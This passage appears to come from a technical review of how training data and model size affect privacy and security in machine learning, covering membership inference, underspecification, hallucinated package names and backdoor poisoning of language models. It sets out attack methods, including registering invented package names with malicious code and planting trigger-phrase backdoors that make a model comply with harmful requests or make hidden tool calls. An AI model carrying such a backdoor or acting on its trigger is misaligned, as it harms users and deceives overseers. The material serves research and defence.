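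The attacker sees an example's features and the model's prediction, and knows the training method, the number of examples and the distribution of the data. They do not know the example's true value or the loss. This restriction is necessary because an interpolating model has zero loss on everything it was trained on, so an attacker who could see the loss would identify training examples perfectly.

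On a training example, the model reproduces the noisy value it was given. Across examples these values have a variance of 1 + σ², however many parameters the model has. On a new example, the predictions shrink as parameters are added, because the minimum-norm weights shrink. Writing g for p/n, and assuming that D is much larger than p, the theorem's formula simplifies to

variance of predictions on new examples ≈ (1 + σ²)/(g − 1)

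When g is well above 2, a large positive or negative prediction therefore suggests membership. The best attacker's advantage is about 0.48 at g = 10 and about 0.80 at g = 101, and it approaches 1 as g grows.

The attacker's advantage rises steadily only above about g = 2. Just above g = 1, predictions on new examples vary more than those on training examples, which also helps the attacker identify members. The two variances become equal at about g = 2, where the attacker has no advantage.

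In this setting, the generalisation gap shrinks as vulnerability grows. Training error is always zero, so the gap equals the test error, which falls from about 2(1 + σ²) at g = 2 to 1.1(1 + σ²) at g = 10. However, because D is so much larger than p, the model misses nearly all the signal and its predictions approach zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a useful network. Tan, Mason and colleagues also found in experiments that vulnerability grew with the number of parameters for three other models, including a non-linear one with random features. Like the theorem, these experiments add parameters while keeping the amount of data fixed.

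### A scaling law for language models

Morris and colleagues varied both quantities. They used the loss-threshold attack on language models trained on text without duplicates, and fitted a curve that predicts its success from the dataset size and the model's capacity. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of "member" guesses that are correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing by coin toss scores 0.5. The law is

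F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × S(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))], where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

As printed, r is the capacity divided by the dataset size, but this ratio appears to be inverted. With unlimited data, r would be 0 and the formula would give an F1 score of about 1, a perfect attack, whereas Morris and colleagues write that the limit is 0.5. If r is instead the dataset size divided by the capacity, the formula gives about 1 for tiny datasets and 0.5 for huge ones, as expected.

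The dataset sizes they used to test the law support this correction. Solving the corrected formula for F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 gives values of r of about 107, 48 and 12. These are in the proportions 8.9 : 4.0 : 1, close to the 9.1 : 4.1 : 1 of the dataset sizes for both test models. The ratio as printed would require more data for a higher score, but they used the smallest datasets for the highest scores.

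The table shows the test results. The tokens-per-parameter figures assume that the dataset sizes are numbers of 64-token sequences, as in the paper's other text experiments.

| Predicted F1 | Tokens per parameter | Observed F1, 125 million parameters | Observed F1, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7.0 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

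Morris and colleagues say the predictions are generally within 1.5 points. The law predicts the overall trend correctly in models much larger than most of those it was fitted to, but its predictions were off by 9.3 and 3.9 points in the middle row, where the curve is steepest.

The corrected r still does not match the data-to-capacity ratio in bits. For the dataset sizes to fit at 3.6 bits per parameter, a 64-token sequence would have to carry about 3,500 bits, or 55 bits per token. Even random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry fewer than 16 bits each. The constants are therefore safe to use only with the paper's own way of counting.

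By this law, the loss attack does no better than chance at 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that it cannot work on the average example in models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Such models may still store information about their training examples, and a stronger attack may find evidence that a loss threshold misses. Membership inference can also succeed when extraction fails. For some of their models, the attack reached an F1 score of 0.97 although they could not extract a single sequence.

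### Stronger attacks on language models

Running LiRA on language models takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train many reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of its experiments used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling that number hardly helped. The table shows the AUC for models trained for one pass over the data at 20 tokens per parameter.

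| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack did better than guessing at every model size, including sizes at which Morris and colleagues' law predicts that thresholding the loss would fail. But its AUC never reached 0.7 and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay roughly level, because the data grew in proportion to the model. Differences in training may account for much of the variation. In another experiment, with a different learning rate, the attack's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model was only 0.573 after one pass over the training data.

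When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset at about 8.3 million examples and changed only the size of the model, larger models leaked more. This agrees with the linear theorem and with the data-to-capacity ratio. When they changed only the amount of data, leakage did not rise or fall steadily. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 with far fewer or far more. The AUC may be lower for very small datasets because a single pass over them gives the model too few training steps to learn much.

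Repetition had a large effect. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 when trained once on its full dataset and 0.744 when trained twice on half of it, for the same total number of tokens. This change doubles the number of passes over each example but also halves the data relative to capacity, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Ten passes over a fixed dataset raised the AUC of the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

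Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the decisions about individual examples were reliable. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the examples. The AUC stayed close to 0.752 across the copies. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. The attack would identify such an example as a member in only about half of the copies. This may be partly because models forget examples they saw early in training, and each copy saw the examples in a different order.

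### One document or a collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed most other sources of uncertainty. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. Beforehand, they assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched by subject area, length and how well the model could already predict them. They then added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data.

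The researchers used the institute's own released model as the comparison. The two models were trained on the same data in the same order, except where the researchers had replaced some of the text with their documents. No real attacker would have such a close reference model. The attack score is the gain in log-likelihood per token between the two models, which is essentially Morris and colleagues' measure of unintended memorisation.

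For the 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and appeared once, training on a document shortened its code by an average of 0.032 bits per token relative to its untrained partner. The trained document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But with one threshold for all documents, the attack identified only 3.8% of the trained documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the attack flagged would be false positives.

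This average covers large differences between types of document. With a separate threshold for each type, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of research papers from arXiv, although training had increased the likelihood of both by similar amounts. The papers' scores varied much more for reasons other than training. With a single threshold for all types, dividing each score by an estimate of its random error raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%.

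The same weak signal, averaged over several pairs, is enough to show that a model was trained on a collection. The difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 0.045 bits per token, larger than its average of 0.032. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.012, which puts the expected effect more than two and a half standard deviations above zero. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test on 13 pairs detects training 80% of the time.

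An attacker would have to use a less perfect reference model. A model trained with the same recipe on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, requiring 14 pairs. The published checkpoint from before the final training stage required 87 pairs.

Repeated exposure makes individual documents much easier to identify, as this table for arXiv papers shows.

| Times in the training data | Average effect (bits per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
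|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.057 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.116 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.230 | 79% |

The attack therefore begins to detect most papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. The percentages are rough because each repeated-exposure row is based on only about 100 pairs, and one or two non-members set the threshold. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32, the most that Banaei and colleagues tested.

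Much of the effect of a single exposure fades as training continues. Documents added in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as later ones, because the learning rate was higher at the start and each exposure changed the model more. The fading is consistent with limited capacity. If each of the 4 trillion tokens in the model's earlier training had left 0.032 bits, the total would be 128 billion bits, but a model with a billion parameters can store only about 3.6 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter.

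### Why earlier benchmarks misled

Before these experiments, several attacks on large language models had reported AUCs of around 0.8 without reference models. The researchers had usually treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so the two groups also differed in topic and vocabulary. As Banaei and colleagues note, Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers could beat the best reported attacks on such benchmarks without access to the model.

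In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) instead drew members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same dataset, the Pile. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 in every subject area except computer code. As the models saw more data, the attacks first became stronger, then weaker. The attacks were stronger when a model made more passes over its data and slightly stronger on larger models.

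Even when the training and test sets are split carefully, it can be hard to tell which set a document came from, because new documents often repeat old text. Duan and colleagues broke each test document into overlapping runs of seven words and looked for them in the training set. On average, they found 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia articles and 76.9% of those from code. A model may therefore have seen much of the text in a document that was not in its training set.

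OLMo 2's matched pairs show that the early attacks had mostly measured how predictable the texts already were before training. When members and non-members were equally predictable before training, the loss attack's AUC fell to 0.519, and no attack without a reference model exceeded 0.566. Formatting differences alone can make an attack appear to work. In one group of papers, the added documents came from LaTeX source files and their untrained partners from PDFs. The institute's model, which had not been trained on either set, still separated them with an AUC of 0.84.

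Reference models do not solve this problem by themselves. Papers from arXiv made up 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues added, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers that they had not added. The average gain on those papers was 0.061 bits per token, almost twice the effect of training on a paper. Testing more documents does not remove this bias. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had added, the collective test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

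## Regions of input where the training data leave behaviour unsettled

Extraction and membership inference exploit what a model has stored about its training examples. Other attacks exploit inputs for which training gave the model little or no guidance. Such inputs can exist even when test error is low, because test error is an average over examples from the same source as the training data. If a classifier is wrong on every input of a kind that makes up one in 10,000 test examples, those errors add only 0.01 percentage points to its test error. An attacker can also choose kinds of input that never occur in the test set and so have no effect on test error.

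These weak spots have several causes, and the effect of adding data or parameters depends on the cause. The training data may never vary in some direction, they may contain a case only once or not at all, or the model may lack the capacity to keep apart the features it needs.

### Directions absent from the data

A linear model with two features computes score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts an input if the score is positive. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature, so if x₂ is 0 in every training example, w₂ keeps its random starting value. If training ends with the weights (2, 0.8), the model accepts the input (1, 0), which scores 2, but rejects (1, −3), which scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. When x₁ = 1, it rejects all inputs with x₂ below −2.5. Had w₂ started at −0.8, it would instead reject those with x₂ above 2.5.

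A million more examples with x₂ = 0 would not change this, and a test set from the same source would not reveal it. Starting w₂ at 0 makes the model ignore x₂, as does a penalty on large weights if training lasts long enough. Ignoring x₂ removes the weakness if x₂ is irrelevant, but a weight of 0 is also wrong if the right answer depends on x₂. An attacker who controls training can also plant a backdoor by choosing w₂.

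If a linear model has more features than training examples, there are some directions in input space that its training data don't cover at all, and natural data barely vary along many others. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* illustrates this with 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, which can vary in 784 independent directions. There may be only 7 to 10 independent ways to change a given image of an 8 and still have a natural-looking 8.

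No training set could cover every possible input. In a 784-pixel image, changing or not changing the lowest bit of each pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ nearly identical images. If 2²⁰ of these changes were harmful, a random one would be harmful with probability 2⁻⁷⁶⁴. Testing with random noise would therefore almost never find the weakness, but an attacker who follows the model's gradient might find it quickly.

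### Models that agree on the test set and differ elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The linear example is underspecified because every value of w₂ gives the same test error.

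To look for this in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger set of images. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on ordinary test images and on altered versions of them, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

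| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. The larger model, trained on more data, was more accurate on every test. Its copies still differed, however, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than twice as much as the ResNet-50 copies did.

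Misleading training data cause a different kind of failure from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that predicts well on such data will use the marks, so all copies should fail in the same way when the marks are missing. When the training procedure is underspecified, which copies fail depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

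A problem is underspecified when a model has more parameters than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed random-feature models that fit their training data exactly. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one model, could triple that model's error but hardly affected another model that had the same test error and different random features.

However, even a model with only two parameters can fit the available data and leave later behaviour unsettled. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from case counts. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 4.5%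 with the second. More precise early counts would not settle which pair is right, but data from later in the epidemic would.

### Facts that appear once or never

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts of the same kind. A model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive a minimum error rate for language models.

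The argument starts from Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample leaves out. If we set aside one training example at random, its fact will be missing from the others exactly when it appeared only once. The share of examples whose fact appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next example will contain a fact that is not in the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, about 20% of new statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data.

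A base model has learned to imitate text but has had no further training as an assistant. If its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, it will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of them will be wrong. For any training method, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

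where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is (how far its probabilities are from actual frequencies). For birthdays W is 364. With s at 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. Ordinary training should bring δ close to zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce its loss.

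The facts that appeared once help to estimate how many facts the model never saw, and the errors can be about those unseen facts. A model could recall every fact that appeared once perfectly and still make these errors, so the minimum applies even to a model with unlimited capacity.

A model can get below the minimum error rate by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes an error, but it imitates ordinary text poorly. They argue that confident errors persist after further training largely because benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

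The result also depends on facts being arbitrary. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or refusals to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its basic bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless one assumes something further about how probability is spread over the unseen facts.

### Invented package names

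Factual errors become a security problem when software acts on them. Programmers build on packages of existing code downloaded from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens.

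The researchers tested 16 models on coding requests. Half the requests came from popular questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. For each sample, the researchers collected the package names in any installation commands and also asked the model which packages the code required. They then checked the names against lists of all the packages on the two registries.

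Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An attacker can send a model typical programming requests, collect the names of nonexistent packages it recommends and publish malicious code under one of them. A programmer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it installs the attacker's package, which can run its code during installation. Checking that the package exists no longer protects the programmer, because the attacker has published it. The attacker needs an account on the package registry but no access to the model's weights or training data.

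The attack works best if the model repeats the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced invented names and repeated each one ten times. The same name reappeared in all ten repeats for 43% of the requests and in none for 39%. Making the model choose more probable tokens did not solve the problem, since the invented name was often the most probable answer.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, and the one open-weight model was no longer worse than the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half of these were a single edit away from a real package's name. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, at least one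 of them with malware. At least 23 other suggested names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

Missing facts explain some of this. All 16 models in the first study invented more names for requests about recent topics, which their training data covered less well. But five models would rarely agree on the same wrong answer if they were guessing at arbitrary facts. Churilov suggests that they learned informal names from the same tutorials or applied real naming conventions too widely. If so, the models have learned a real pattern but lack data on its exceptions.

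### More features than dimensions

A model can also fail on familiar kinds of input because it cannot represent the distinction it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". This is underfitting, and it shows up in ordinary test error. By contrast, a network in superposition represents all the features it needs, but they overlap.

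Researchers often treat a feature, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. When most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

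Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81 from the reading of each of the two features on the far side. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the network can filter out most of these false readings, but an attacker can make them add up. Raising a feature's two neighbours by 0.2 and lowering the other two by 0.2 raises its reading by 0.2 × (2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.81), or about 0.45, although the feature itself has not changed. In a wide layer where 1,000 features each overlap a target by only 0.05, changing each by 0.02 in the right direction moves the target's reading by 1.

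This shortage concerns the width of a layer and the number of features the task requires, so none of the ratios of data to model size measures it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to small input changes. They passed 100 features through 20 dimensions and made the features rarer, so that the network packed more of them into those dimensions. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and both fell when they trained the networks on adversarial examples. However, some networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

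Gorton and Lewis's evidence for a real image classifier is indirect, because they had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 directly and measure the effect on robustness. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into separate features, on several versions of ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition.

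Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Their small network had to pick the class with the most evidence, and each class had its own direction in a narrow layer. All 1,000 attacks failed when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Robustness fell steadily as they added classes without widening the layer.

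Successful attacks on the narrow layers closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on the data. With independent features, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between features forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This may be one reason attackers can succeed by developing their attacks on a substitute model.

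In image classifiers, the pattern was weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers. With two dimensions in that layer, the correlation between the overlaps and the effects of successful attacks on the other classes was 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, it was 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. The linear model with the unused weight is also vulnerable without superposition, since it has a separate dimension for each of its two features.

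The amount of data also affects what a network stores in superposition. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained similar toy networks on limited datasets. Networks trained on little data stored individual training examples as overlapping directions, while those trained on more data stored features. Test loss showed double descent between the two regimes. A network that stores examples presumably responds to a new input according to how closely the input happens to resemble them. The researchers call this work very preliminary, and nobody has established that large models switch in the same way.

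### Whether more data or parameters would help

Go programs show that gaps in training data can be hard to close by adding more data. KataGo, which plays far better than any human, learned mainly from games against itself, so its training data contain few positions that it would not normally create. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger. This worked even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so other programs share the weakness.

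KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers trained against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from that attacker too, but another, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. The retraining did help, since both win rates were lower than the original attack's against the original program.

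These results are consistent with the training data lacking certain positions. Each round of retraining covered some shapes and left others for the next attacker to find. A shortage of capacity may also have contributed, but the results cannot separate the two causes.

More data from the usual source help most with rare facts. In the earlier example of 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of new cases come from subgroups absent from the training data when there are 50,000 training examples. The share falls to 12% with 100,000 examples and 2.4% with 500,000. However, real collections of facts keep growing, as new people and packages appear after training ends.

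The evidence on parameter count is mixed. Among the open models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, the smallest, a DeepSeek model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of invented package names, at 13.6%. In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.6% against 4.1%). These models also differ in their training, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

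Extra width reduces superposition only if the network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers whose internal representation had 384 dimensions, with no narrow layer. Under weak weight decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and under the strongest they tested, only six did. As the number of dimensions in use fell, the attacks followed the overlaps between classes more closely. Weight decay can therefore crowd features into fewer dimensions while also shrinking unused weights, as in the linear example.

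Facts missing from a model's weights can be supplied with the request. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving eight models retrieved information with each request cut their average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%.

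## Backdoors planted through spare capacity

An attacker who can add training examples can control a model's behaviour on inputs where the clean training data do not determine it. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible, using a spam filter as their example.

The attacker adds a small mark, such as an unusual character, to ordinary spam emails and gets them into the training set with the label "not spam". The filter learns to treat the mark as a sign of legitimate email, so the attacker can later get spam through by marking it. The filter still classifies unmarked email correctly, so tests on ordinary email don't reveal the backdoor.

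### When a backdoor is possible

The second rule needs room in the model. Manoj and Blum measure this room by memorisation capacity, which counts sets of inputs, not bits of storage. Their definition starts with a classifier that labels all real data correctly, and k non-overlapping sets of inputs that real data have no chance of producing. A class of classifiers can memorise these sets if it can give them any combination of labels, one label per set, without changing the classifier's behaviour on real data. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of such sets that the class can memorise, and it is never larger than the VC dimension.

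Suppose the real data consist of two points, (1, 0) with a positive label and (−1, 0) with a negative one, so the correct rule is the sign of the first coordinate. The trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate. The attacker adds one poisoned example, (−1, 1), with a positive label. A linear classifier with weights (1, 2) gives the three points scores of 1, −1 and −1 + 2 = 1, so it fits all of them. The weights (1, 0) classify the real data equally well but give the triggered point its true, negative label. Since linear classifiers can give the triggered point either label while still classifying the real data correctly, their memorisation capacity here is at least 1.

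The same reasoning applies in more dimensions. If real data occupy only s of d dimensions and a trigger can add any vector, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. For example, if real data occupy ten of 1,000 dimensions, the capacity is at least 990.

Manoj and Blum proved two theorems about this quantity, restricted to sets that a permitted trigger can produce. If the capacity is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and with a capacity of k the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed by their definition.

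The theorems assume two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and a set of classifiers that includes the correct one. The learner picks a classifier from this set with the fewest training errors. The attacker knows the correct classifier and the distribution of real data, and the trigger must not change the true label of any real input. For the attack to succeed, the learner must be able to fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and the trained model must give nearly all triggered inputs the attacker's label, however many clean examples the learner collects.

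With zero capacity, any classifier that responds to the trigger misclassifies some real data, so the errors show up given enough clean data. Linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity when real data fill a whole region around the origin, because any rotation of the boundary mislabels some real inputs. If the real data in the two-point example also included points like (−1, 1) with their true labels, the weights (1, 2) would misclassify them.

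But data that cover every possible input do not guarantee zero capacity. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label switches once in that range, and the learner can use up to five switches. It can use the four spare switches to flip the labels of two isolated points. A single point has zero probability under a uniform distribution, so accuracy on real data stays the same. Even zero capacity rules out only attacks that meet the strict definition. An attacker may settle for a trigger that works most of the time and slightly lowers the model's accuracy.

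### Random triggers and the margin

The attacker does not always need to know which directions the real data leave unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any small set of directions. If the real data occupy s of d dimensions, on average a fraction s/d of a random trigger's squared length lies within them. If they occupy 10 of 1,000 dimensions, a trigger of length 1 typically has a component of length about 0.1 within those 10 dimensions and one of about 0.995 in the other 990.

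The trigger's component inside the data's s-dimensional subspace must be shorter than the margin γ, the distance between the correct boundary and the nearest real input, so that it cannot change an input's true label. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger works with high probability once the number of input dimensions d exceeds a constant times s log(s/δ)/γ², where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Adding input dimensions that the real data do not use therefore makes a blind attack on a linear model easier.

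Requiring a wide margin can sometimes reveal poisoned training data. In the two-point example, the boundary for the clean data lies a distance of 1 from both points. With the poisoned point added, no line through the origin can separate the classes with a margin above 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the clean data is known in advance to allow a margin of 1, failure to fit the training set at that margin may indicate tampering.

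This check works only for triggers no larger than the margin. If the trigger adds 10 to the second coordinate, the weights (1, 0.2) fit all three points with a margin of 0.98, and the check can barely detect the poison. A trigger that large may be easier to notice in the data.

Manoj and Blum also considered a learner that knows the set of possible triggers and trains against the worst of them on each example. With enough data, either the resulting classifier resists the backdoor or the worst-case training loss stays high, which is a reason to reject the data. In their trials on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. They also proved that, if poison makes up only a limited share of the data, learning a resistant classifier and filtering out enough of the poison are nearly equivalent problems, so a method for one gives a method for the other.

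### The number of poisoned examples

According to the first theorem, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack is

m = constant × (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail. The number of clean examples does not appear, since more of the same clean data leave an unused weight just as free. If the clean dataset grows and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, their share can become vanishingly small without weakening the attack.

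Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same independence in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

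The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. The largest model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, compared with 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model.

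The theorem does not fully explain this result. Its formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may also work. Because the formula contains the VC dimension, that number is far too large to be useful for a model with billions of parameters. These models also had no obvious spare capacity. At 20 tokens per parameter and even one bit per token, the training data contain 20 bits per parameter, more than five times the storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. The backdoor needs little storage because the model has to learn only one simple rule about a phrase that clean text does not contain.

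In other experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data more widely. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Putting many in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

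The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results.

The number 250 is specific to that experiment. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the attack required more than 250.

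The amount of clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully attacked models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. With too few clean examples, a model may learn to misbehave even without the trigger, which makes the attack easy to notice.

### Trigger strength and unused directions

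The share of poisoned examples matters again when clean data vary in the trigger's direction. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a model of this case. Two classes of normally distributed data overlap, and the attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and changes the labels of those examples. The clean data vary in every direction, so the classifier has no unused weight to set aside for the trigger.

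In a linear model, the learned weight in the trigger's direction is proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test input moves it by α in that direction, which changes its score by an amount proportional to πα². An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to be equally successful.

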